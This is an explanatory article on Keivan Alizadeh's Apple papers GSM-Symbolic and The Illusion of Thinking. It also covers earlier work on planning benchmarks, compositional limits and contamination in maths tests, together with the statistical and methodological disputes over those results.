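# Keivan Alizadeh's Apple reasoning papers and earlier research on planning, compositional limits and benchmark contamination in language models

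## The two Apple papers and the research they built on

Keivan Alizadeh is a machine-learning researcher at Apple and a co-author of two papers that cast doubt on how well language models reason. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. By doing this repeatedly, it can answer questions, write code or work through a maths problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) examines whether high scores on a popular set of school maths questions are evidence of reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) examines how newer models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, handle puzzles as they get larger.

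Other researchers had already published similar doubts. A group at Arizona State University had been testing language models on planning since 2022, a team led from the Allen Institute for AI had studied how models fail on problems with many steps, and the company Scale AI had checked whether models had memorised the maths questions. How much the Apple papers added to this work varies by experiment.

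### Authors and publication

Each paper has six authors, and Alizadeh led neither. He is listed second on *GSM-Symbolic*, after Iman Mirzadeh, and third on *The Illusion of Thinking*, after Parshin Shojaee and Mirzadeh, who are equal first authors. Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar also worked on both papers.

Both papers reached major machine-learning conferences. The first, *GSM-Symbolic*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025). The second came out on 7 June 2025, according to PPC Land's *Apple study exposes fundamental limits in AI reasoning models through puzzle tests*, and Apple (2025) listed it among the company's papers for that December's Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

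Mirzadeh has done much of the public explaining. He is the guest on Metacast's *GSMSymbolic paper* (2025), a podcast episode of more than an hour. Apple's conference schedule, *Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) 2025* (2025), lists him as the speaker for the company's talk on reasoning. Alizadeh's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, gives his interest as "LLM efficiency" (LLM stands for large language model). That fits his earlier work on a method for compressing neural networks, which appears with him as co-author in a list of conference papers from Apple (2022).

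Alizadeh's most recent paper, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), presents a method for getting better answers from models. A model writes eight candidate programs that search a very long text. The method keeps the programs that agree on the most common answer, then chooses among them by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. On one set of research questions spread over 1,000 documents, this raised an open model's accuracy from 37.1% to 59.7%. Alizadeh and Shojaee are equal first authors, so this paper is a better guide to his research than either of the two critiques.

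### The tests and their vocabulary

The maths questions come from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them for testing. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) to diagnose why models that matched people on many tasks still struggled with multi-step arithmetic. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. A solver might write that two letters make 6 pages, that doing this twice a week makes 12, and that 52 weeks make 624. When a model writes out steps like these before its final answer, they are called its chain of thought.

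A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. Researchers measure how much reasoning a model does by counting its thinking tokens, the units of text it produces before the answer.

By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K. They might have learned to solve such problems, or they might have seen these particular problems in training. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) examined the second possibility, called data contamination, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Contamination inflates a model's score because the test questions, or close copies of them, are in its training data. Developers filter their data, for instance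 by removing passages that share long runs of words with a test, but this can miss paraphrases.

A planning task gives a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a goal, and asks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) write it as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the initial state and G the goal. The domain contains the facts that can be true or false and the actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. In Blocksworld, a classic domain of stacked blocks and a single hand, putting down a block has the precondition that the hand is holding it. Its effects are that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the hand is empty.

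One of their Blocksworld problems starts with a red block on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan took six because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily, but it still counts as correct because it reaches the goal. A program can check this by following the plan action by action, so no human has to judge it. Another program can generate new problems with as many blocks as a researcher wants.

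### Earlier work, 2022 to 2024

PlanBench was the earliest of these papers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State, and his group posted the original version in June 2022 and later enlarged it to about 26,250 prompts. They objected that most claims about planning by language models rested on everyday tasks, where nobody could tell whether a model was planning or recalling similar plans. They therefore included obfuscated tasks, which keep the logic of a problem but replace its meaningful words with misleading or random ones. They also listed GSM8K among the benchmarks that need only shallow reasoning.

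Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, examined why models fail, not just whether they do. They chose three tasks that require combining smaller steps: multiplying long numbers, solving logic-grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. For each task they drew a computation graph, a diagram of an algorithm's run in which each node is an intermediate value and the arrows show which values it was computed from. They could then measure difficulty by the length of the longest path through the graph, called compositional depth, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

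Dziri and colleagues hypothesized that models match pieces of a problem to similar pieces in their training data instead of applying general rules. They also hypothesized that early errors spread, so a model can fail on long problems even when it handles single steps well. They warned that shortcuts can create a "false illusion of performing compositional reasoning". Two years later, Apple's researchers also used the word "illusion" in a paper title.

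In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues released GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that had merely memorised the old questions should score lower on the new ones. Some models did score lower, but the team concluded that even the most affected models could solve problems they had never seen.

The last of these earlier studies came out a few weeks before *GSM-Symbolic*. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran PlanBench on o1 within a week of its preview release. They treated o1 as a new kind of system and called it a "Large Reasoning Model", the term Apple's puzzle paper would use nine months later. In their view, ordinary language models perform approximate retrieval from training data, while o1 seemed to have been built for approximate reasoning.

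### What Apple's researchers say they added

Both Apple papers cite this literature. Mirzadeh and colleagues refer to "a considerable body of work" suggesting that reasoning in language models is fragile, including Kambhampati and PlanBench, and summarise the computation-graph analysis of *Faith and Fate* in a sentence. They say that their work "builds upon these findings" and that their results support the existing hypothesis that current models cannot do formal mathematical reasoning.

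Mirzadeh and colleagues claim their contribution is in measurement. GSM8K gives a model one score on one fixed set of questions. They turned 100 of these questions into templates, with variables in place of names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. This shows how much a model's score varies across versions, and experimenters can also make the questions longer or shorter. They contrast this with two similar benchmarks. GSM-Plus, another collection of GSM8K variants, has a fixed size and no templates, and GSM1k was not public.

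*The Illusion of Thinking* raises the same concern about contamination, this time in reasoning models. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was no harder, but models did worse. This pattern would make sense if the 2024 questions had leaked into the models' training data. The team could not prove that with public exams, so they moved to four puzzles whose size they could control. One was Blocks World, which Kambhampati's group had been using for three years.

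*The Illusion of Thinking* does not claim to have invented this kind of test. It says controllable environments "are not uncommon" and includes *Faith and Fate* and PlanBench among its examples. It describes the o1 study as closely related, but says its own work goes further by comparing matched pairs of models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and by examining the chain of thought as well as the final answer. It credits the o1 study with showing how much o1 had improved on earlier models, but omits the finding that o1's accuracy dropped on larger problems, which is the result closest to its own main finding.

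### The claim at stake

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the process by which an agent, human or machine, uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The word "novel" matters most, because without it a system that reproduced a stored solution would count as reasoning. They compare the distinction to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. They also tie it to the more practical abilities of applying known steps to longer inputs, splitting a problem into parts, and combining the parts again.

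Apple's researchers hypothesise that the models of 2024 tried to replicate solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning in this sense. They grant that models do more than memorise words and can match fairly abstract patterns of reasoning, but argue that this still falls short of formal reasoning. "Approximate retrieval", as Kambhampati's group calls it, and path matching in *Faith and Fate* are similar ideas. Apple's team applied the idea more widely than Kambhampati's group was willing to, because its sample of 25 models included o1-preview and o1-mini.

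The definition is hard to use as a test. Whether a goal is novel depends on what the model saw in training, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Researchers have to approximate novelty by changing the numbers, scrambling the words or enlarging the puzzle, and each change can make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to novelty. A wrong answer may come from an arithmetic error or a misread sentence rather than a missing general rule. A correct answer is ambiguous too, since a rewritten question may still resemble something in the training data. The paper also defines "logical" reasoning but uses "formal", "genuine" and "true" reasoning without saying whether these are stricter standards.

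Shojaee and colleagues more often ask whether reasoning models can generalise or rely on "different forms of pattern matching". Their abstract on Apple's website ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", while another version of the paper omits "crucial" and "true" from the phrase. Mirzadeh went further than either version in a December 2025 talk. According to the talk's abstract on the NeurIPS site, true reasoning also includes generating novel hypotheses, and current systems largely lack the abilities it requires.

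The two Apple papers and the research they built on are about what models can do and how they do it. Neither Apple paper contains an argument about existential risk from AI in its main text, and using these results to argue for or against such a risk would require further premises about which abilities make a system dangerous.

### Four ways of adding to earlier work

The claim that Apple's result was not new can mean several things, because a later study can add to an earlier one in at least four ways.

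1. It can report a new finding, an effect that nobody had described before. Shojaee and colleagues offer one candidate: near the point where reasoning models begin to fail, they spend fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles get harder.
2. It can measure a known effect better. Fifty versions of a question show how much a score moves by chance of wording and numbers, which a single version cannot.
3. It can test a new class of model. *Faith and Fate* used GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a similar failure in a reasoning model would be news even if the task were old.
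4. It can support a stronger inference, by ruling out a rival explanation that the earlier study left open. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm for a puzzle into the prompt, they were trying to separate failure to find a method from failure to carry one out.

An experiment may do well on one of these counts and poorly on another. For example, a more precise measurement doesn't necessarily explain why a model failed. Reporting 50 scores instead of one describes the drop in accuracy more exactly, but the cause could still be pattern matching, careless arithmetic or misreading.

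## Rewritten maths questions: GSM-Symbolic and earlier tests for memorisation

Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a question by changing the question and asking again. Before GSM-Symbolic came out in October 2024, other researchers had done this with maths problems by adding irrelevant sentences, swapping the numbers, and writing new questions of the same kind. Kambhampati's obfuscated Blocksworld is a similar test for planning.

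### Earlier tests, 2023 to 2024

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems. In one, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. Given an added sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96 under one style of prompt and $960 under another.

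The team varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentence to produce 58,052 questions, called GSM-IC, and tested models on 4,000 of them. With chain of thought, an OpenAI model solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an added sentence. It solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 original problems. Added sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones.

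Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%. Showing it a solved example that contained an irrelevant sentence raised accuracy to 76.8%, and taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised accuracy to 88.1%. Shi and colleagues concluded that models can learn, to some extent, to ignore irrelevant sentences.

The next tests used templates to generate questions. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K, as short programs that generate new versions. One original problem asks for the probability that the two E's in a random arrangement of "SIXTEEN" are not next to each other. The program replaces "SIXTEEN" with other strings of letters that have two E's and works out the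 new answer. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

Srivastava and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. The "reasoning gap" is the percentage of the original score that a model loses under this rule. GPT-4's score fell from 25.98% to 10.82%, a gap of 58.35%, which was the smallest of any model they tested. The strictness of the rule explains little of this gap, which was already close to its final size with a single new version. A bigger problem is that the models answered without optimised chain-of-thought prompting, and the researchers expected better prompts to shrink the gap.

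For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had people write new questions from scratch. This avoids a weakness of templates, each of which can only produce close variants of one old question. Their main difficulty was showing that the new questions were no harder than the old ones. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also asked people to pick out the one GSM1k question from a group of five, and people were right 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions or 4.36 GSM1k questions.

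The largest drop in accuracy was 8%. Several model families, notably Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new questions at almost every model size, while the accuracy of the leading models of the time barely fell. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation, but the correlation was modest (0.36). One of the most affected models assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspected that information about GSM8K solutions had reached it indirectly, through its synthetic training data.

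### How GSM-Symbolic works

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K questions into templates. In one question, a set of 62 toys includes 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. The rest are bouncy balls, and the task is to find how many there are, which is 14. To turn such a question into a template, an annotator sets a range for each variable and adds conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring it to be a whole number.

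The team made 50 versions of each of its 100 templates and arranged them into 50 tests of 100 questions, each with one version of every template. They reviewed ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. The team gave each of the 25 models eight solved examples before each question, and the models wrote out their steps.

GSM-Symbolic reports four kinds of test: changing names, changing numbers, adding or removing clauses that affect the answer, and adding clauses that don't. The table below gives average scores, in per cent, for five of the models. The second column gives scores on questions with both names and numbers changed.

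| Model | Original 100 questions | Names and numbers changed | One clause added | Two clauses added | No-Op clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

When only the names changed, a model's original score was usually near the middle of its 50 new scores. Changing the numbers lowered the average and widened the spread, and changing both had a larger effect. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, lost about eight points, while GPT-4o lost almost nothing. Srivastava and colleagues had already changed the numbers in test questions, but reporting a model's accuracy as a distribution over 50 tests was new.

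GSM-Symbolic also introduced a series of questions made progressively harder by adding clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. In the next version, the rate falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the call $24. A further clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings it to $18. With two added clauses, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94.0%.

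Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, as they would expect if the models were matching patterns. A fixed chance of error per step would remove a similar share of the score each time, but Gemma2-9b-it lost 14% of its score with the first added clause and 39% of the remainder with the second. The team acknowledges that a clause doesn't always add one step, however, and a conditional discount may be harder than another price band. The o1-preview result is also hard to reconcile with a general claim about language models.

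**No-Op clauses.** In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Every model did worse on these questions, and Phi-3-mini's score fell from 85.0% to 18.0%. Adding an irrelevant sentence repeats the GSM-IC experiment on newer models. GSM-Plus, which *GSM-Symbolic* cites for other reasons, is another precedent. It includes on-topic but unnecessary sentences that reduced the scores of leading models, according to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025).

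Apple's new test put eight solved versions of the same question before the No-Op question. These showed the correct method with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. Accuracy stayed within a standard deviation of its earlier level for the main models tested, although some weaker models improved a lot. The team also tried eight solved No-Op questions on other subjects, which showed how to ignore the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These results differ from what Shi and colleagues found with solved examples, and they are Apple's best argument that prompting alone can't fix the problem.

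It is less clear that the result supports the pattern-matching explanation. A model that copies the steps of similar questions should do very well after seeing eight solutions to the same question. The solved versions also lack the extra clause, so a model may take the clause as the one new fact it needs to use.

### The statistical dispute

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed Apple's published figures in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), an article on the ICLR conference's blog track. They first object to Apple's surprise that scores varied between the 50 tests. If a model has probability p of answering each of N independent questions correctly, the standard deviation of its total is √(Np(1 − p)). For Gemma2-9b-it, with 100 questions and p = 0.791, this is √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 4.1 points, which is more than the 2.99 Apple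 reports.

The model's scores therefore varied less than they would by chance if the questions were independent, probably because all 50 tests use the same templates and some templates are easy or hard in every version. The formula also gives more variation as accuracy falls towards 50%, so the wider spread on longer questions doesn't necessarily mean that pattern matching had become harder. For Gemma2-9b-it with two added clauses, the formula gives 4.9 points, but Apple reports 6.0. Either those tests effectively had fewer than 100 independent questions or something else added to the variation.

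The second objection is that the average drop may also be due to chance, because the original score comes from only 100 questions. When Ivanova and colleagues compared the two scores for each model, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference. Three models did worse on GSM-Symbolic and one, Llama3-8b, did better. But in Apple's results, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8b have identical GSM-Symbolic scores and standard deviations, although their original scores differ by 13 points. The same is true of Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse. If someone copied a row by mistake, two of the four significant results are unreliable.

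Testing models together gave weak evidence of a real decline. For seven models chosen to be roughly independent, the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. For another set of seven, it was 0.078.

A real decline could also come from harder arithmetic. Apple's toy template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can't reproduce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points, compared with an overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimate was only 0.8 points. The other 99 templates may differ.

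Mirzadeh and colleagues checked Gemma2-9b-it's arithmetic by extracting the calculations from its answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. On a question with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two percentage points, which leaves most of the model's eight-point drop unexplained.

Apple's team replied in the appendices of the conference version. Their own significance test treated the original score as exact and compared the 50 new scores with it, and most models showed a significant difference. They concede that under their critics' assumptions "our results would likewise be statistically non-significant", but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone should get either every version of a question right or every version wrong, depending on whether they truly understand it. They give the example of a student who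 can do all ten primary-school questions on a test and none of the ten secondary-school ones. Treating each answer as a coin toss with a 50% chance of success would misdescribe that student. They also found that Gemma2-9b sometimes solved the original version of a question but failed it when only the names were changed.

This reply defends a different claim from the one in the abstract. It shows that a model can be inconsistent about a single question even if its average score never falls. The names-only test also rules out larger numbers as the cause. But the standard is close to perfection, and people make slips too. The team believes such slips are very rare in grade-school arithmetic but reports no test on people.

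In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the open models, with access to the individual answers that Ivanova and colleagues lacked. The later analysis allowed for some templates being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models, before any correction for testing so many. Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that numbers in GSM-Symbolic questions tend to be larger than in the originals. When they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

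The causes seemed to differ between models. The effect disappeared for Phi-2 when it wrote a Python program to do the calculations, which points to arithmetic errors. For Gemma-2b it disappeared when the solved examples listed the given quantities first, which suggests trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Długosz and colleagues found just two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, for which they had no explanation except learned patterns. All the models they tested were small and from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't establish how larger models behave.

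### Are the No-Op clauses really irrelevant?

The statistical objections do not apply to the No-Op result. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on the No-Op questions, and called these the most interesting results for the debate about reasoning. The dispute over these results is about whether the added clauses are irrelevant.

Some of Apple's examples are clear. In one, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the task is to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview applied the discount and answered $261.90. Another example is less clear. The task is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Apple's intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the condition was meant to affect the answer. Both o1 models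 subtracted the donated items.

In March 2026, independent researchers tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its No-Op questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses. On the resulting 945 usable questions, the models' scores fell about as much as in Apple's paper. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 remove every question whose clause might reasonably affect the answer. It kept a clause about four of the boys being siblings of some of the girls, for example, but rejected one in which officials reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. On the 117 questions that remained, scores fell by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o also did well on these questions, so newer models can't fully explain the change.

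This is good evidence that ambiguity produced much of the drop in the new set, and weaker evidence about Apple's set, which might contain fewer ambiguous clauses. The two auditing models often disagreed, with GPT-5.5 keeping 12% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 keeping 36%, but the result held with either selection. With 117 questions, the test could miss a drop of a few points, but not a 30-point drop. Using a language model as the auditor is also somewhat circular. If a clause tends to mislead language models, the auditor may call it ambiguous and remove it, even when a careful person would find it harmless.

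Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined a model's internal states to find where the error occurs. They also had to rebuild the No-Op questions and have people check them. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. They found that it first drops the details of the story, then chooses the operations, fills in the numbers, and computes the answer. They located the second stage by copying the model's internal state from one version of a question into another version that had an extra step, and checking how this changed the output.

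No-Op clauses disrupted this second stage, the choice of operations. A small group of components carried information from the irrelevant clause into the plan. Qu and Gomes strengthened the components that counteracted the wrong plan, which corrected about half of the failures without retraining the model. This suggests that the model follows an orderly method with a weak point, rather than copying familiar solutions. It does not show that the method is formal reasoning in Apple's sense.

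Tests in other languages suggest that the weakness persisted after the models of 2024. *BanglaMATH* (2025) includes 60 hand-written Bangla questions with irrelevant details, and neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 was strongly robust to them. Kosei Uemura's publications page at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, describes MGSM-Pro, which applies Apple's approach to nine languages. Changing the digits greatly reduced performance in many languages with little training data. This could reflect weaker command of the language as well as weaker reasoning. *DAGGER* (2026) introduces another Bangla benchmark, DistractMath-BN. Some of its distractors give a quantity of the same kind of object but for a different person or place, which makes them less ambiguous than some of Apple's clauses.

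### Similar results, opposite conclusions

GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic produced similar results on ordinary rewritten questions. Several small open models appeared to lose accuracy, while the strongest models lost little or none. Both teams named data contamination as a possible cause. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that "overfit models are still capable of reasoning", while Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

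Both teams tested Phi-2. Its accuracy dropped by 6% on GSM1k, though it still solved more than half of the new questions. On GSM-Symbolic, its accuracy fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. Zhang and colleagues emphasised the questions Phi-2 could still solve, which it couldn't have memorised because people had only just written them. Mirzadeh and colleagues focused on the drop, because changing the numbers in a question should not affect a solver that understands the method.

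The teams were applying different standards. Most of these models could do some reasoning, if that means solving unfamiliar problems more often than memory or luck would allow. None fully met the stricter standard of applying a rule correctly whenever it fits, though a tired student might not meet it either. *Faith and Fate* offers separate evidence for pattern matching, based on how often parts of a solution appear in the training data. The rewritten questions alone show that some models were less reliable than their GSM8K scores suggested, but not which account of the cause is correct.

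## Puzzles of growing size: Apple's results and Kambhampati's planning tests

Changing a school maths question can make it harder in ways that are difficult to measure. Researchers have more control over the difficulty of a puzzle, because they can add a block or a disk without changing the rules.

### Mystery Blocksworld and the o1 study

PlanBench's main planning test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. Valmeekam and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them after seeing one solved example. In the obfuscated version, Mystery Blocksworld, everything has a misleading name. "Attack" means pick up a block from the table, "feast" means take a block off another block, "succumb" means put a block down, and "overcome" means stack one block on another. A block "craves" the one it sits on.

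In one problem, object b craves object c, and the goal is for c to crave b. The solver should feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from b. This means taking b off c, putting it on the table, picking up c and stacking it on b. A conventional planning program uses only the problem's logic, so the new names don't affect it.

The strange terms made a large difference to the language models of September 2024. In the o1 study, Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the Mystery version. Valmeekam and colleagues then added a dictionary to the prompt that translated each strange term back into blocks and hands. GPT-4 rose only to 10%, although a model that could combine translating with planning should have closed most of the gap, since language models translate well.

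The reasoning model o1-preview did much better, solving 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. The Mystery names had been public for two years and might have been in its training data, so the team also tested it on versions that used random strings of letters and digits instead. The model still solved 37.3% of these.

o1-preview did worse on larger problems, solving 23.6% of 110 plain Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Size may not explain the whole drop, because the study's example prompts give the small problems in English and the larger ones in PDDL, a formal language for planning. The group had earlier found that ordinary models do worse with PDDL.

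The number of thinking tokens o1-preview used levelled off on problems with longer solutions. The team suspected that OpenAI had capped the model's thinking, which might have lowered its accuracy. It was therefore unclear whether o1-preview was unable to solve the larger problems or had too few tokens to solve them.

### Kambhampati's case for external verifiers

Kambhampati's group holds that ordinary language models plan by approximate retrieval, so their plans may or may not work. The group's remedy, called LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with a verifier, a separate program that checks each plan against the rules. If a plan fails, the verifier can return a description of the error, and the model tries again. The system outputs only plans that have passed the check. With older models, it solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

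Classical planners, which are search programs built for such problems, did better still. One, Fast Downward, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per plain problem and cost $42 per 100 problems.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend this account to reasoning models. When DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, was trained, verifiers checked its attempts at many problems, and training made the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Kambhampati and colleagues see this as moving the checking in LLM-Modulo from when the model is used to when it is trained. Such training can make a model much better at guessing plans, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is correct.

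### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles whose solutions lengthen at different rates as the puzzle grows.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving any checker backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
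| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs, growing roughly in line with n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one interleaved stack, with one spare space | Roughly in line with n |

Eight disks therefore need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. For each model and puzzle size, the team analysed 25 answers, and a simulator checked every move. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence was legal and reached the goal, though it didn't have to be the shortest.

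One matched pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. The other was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. In one analysis, the team gave both models in a pair the same total number of tokens, so that the ordinary model could make more attempts, and checked whether any attempt succeeded.

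Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, although this happened at larger sizes for the reasoning models. The team calls this an accuracy collapse. For example, R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi 18.2% of the time and never solved the nine-disk version.

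A model's accuracy collapsed at very different sizes on different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

As a puzzle grew, the reasoning models at first used more thinking tokens. Most surprisingly, they began to use fewer near the point of collapse, even though they were mostly well below their token limits. The decline was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how far these models' reasoning can scale.

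### What was new

Apple's Blocks World result repeats the o1 study's finding with newer models, which also solve small problems and fail on large ones. The other three puzzles make it harder to attribute the failures to something peculiar to Blocksworld, such as the number of possible moves at each step.

The matched pairs are a clearer advance. The o1 study compared o1-preview with models that may have differed from it in size, data and training. Turning Claude's thinking mode on and off keeps much more constant, so it gives better evidence of what the thinking contributes. The comparison showed that thinking helps on medium-sized puzzles and can be wasteful on small ones, which a study of o1 alone could not show.

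The decline in thinking tokens was also new. For o1-preview, the count had only levelled off, which a hidden cap could explain. A cap is a poor explanation for the decline in the Claude and DeepSeek models, because Apple's researchers set the limit for those models themselves. However, they give no such limit for o3-mini, which had the steepest decline.

Apple's paper treats token count as a measure of "reasoning effort", but Kambhampati and colleagues reject that interpretation for reasoning models in general. Their evidence includes an experiment in *Performative Thinking?* (2025), for which Palod, Stechly and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training data included every step of the search by A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers knew how much working each maze should need.

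On new mazes of the type used in training, the length of the model's working roughly matched that of A*, but on some other types it did not. On grids with no walls, the easiest problems, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, concludes that length is more closely related to how unfamiliar a problem is than to how much computation it needs.

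Palod and colleagues do not cite the Apple paper, but their result suggests another explanation for the decline. Large puzzles are probably rarer in training data than small ones, and the length of the answer may stop tracking difficulty once a puzzle is unfamiliar. This doesn't explain why Apple's models wrote less, though, since unfamiliar mazes often made Palod and colleagues' small model write far too much.

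Some commentators noticed the overlap with earlier work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, joked in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (BLOG@CACM) that the Apple paper had both "GaryMarcus'd" and "Kambhampati'd" the models. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025) that it looked like "a more thorough example" of the many trick questions that already exposed failings in these models.

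### Objections and Apple's replies

Three days after the Apple paper came out, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Apple's researchers later revised their paper and added an appendix to answer their critics.

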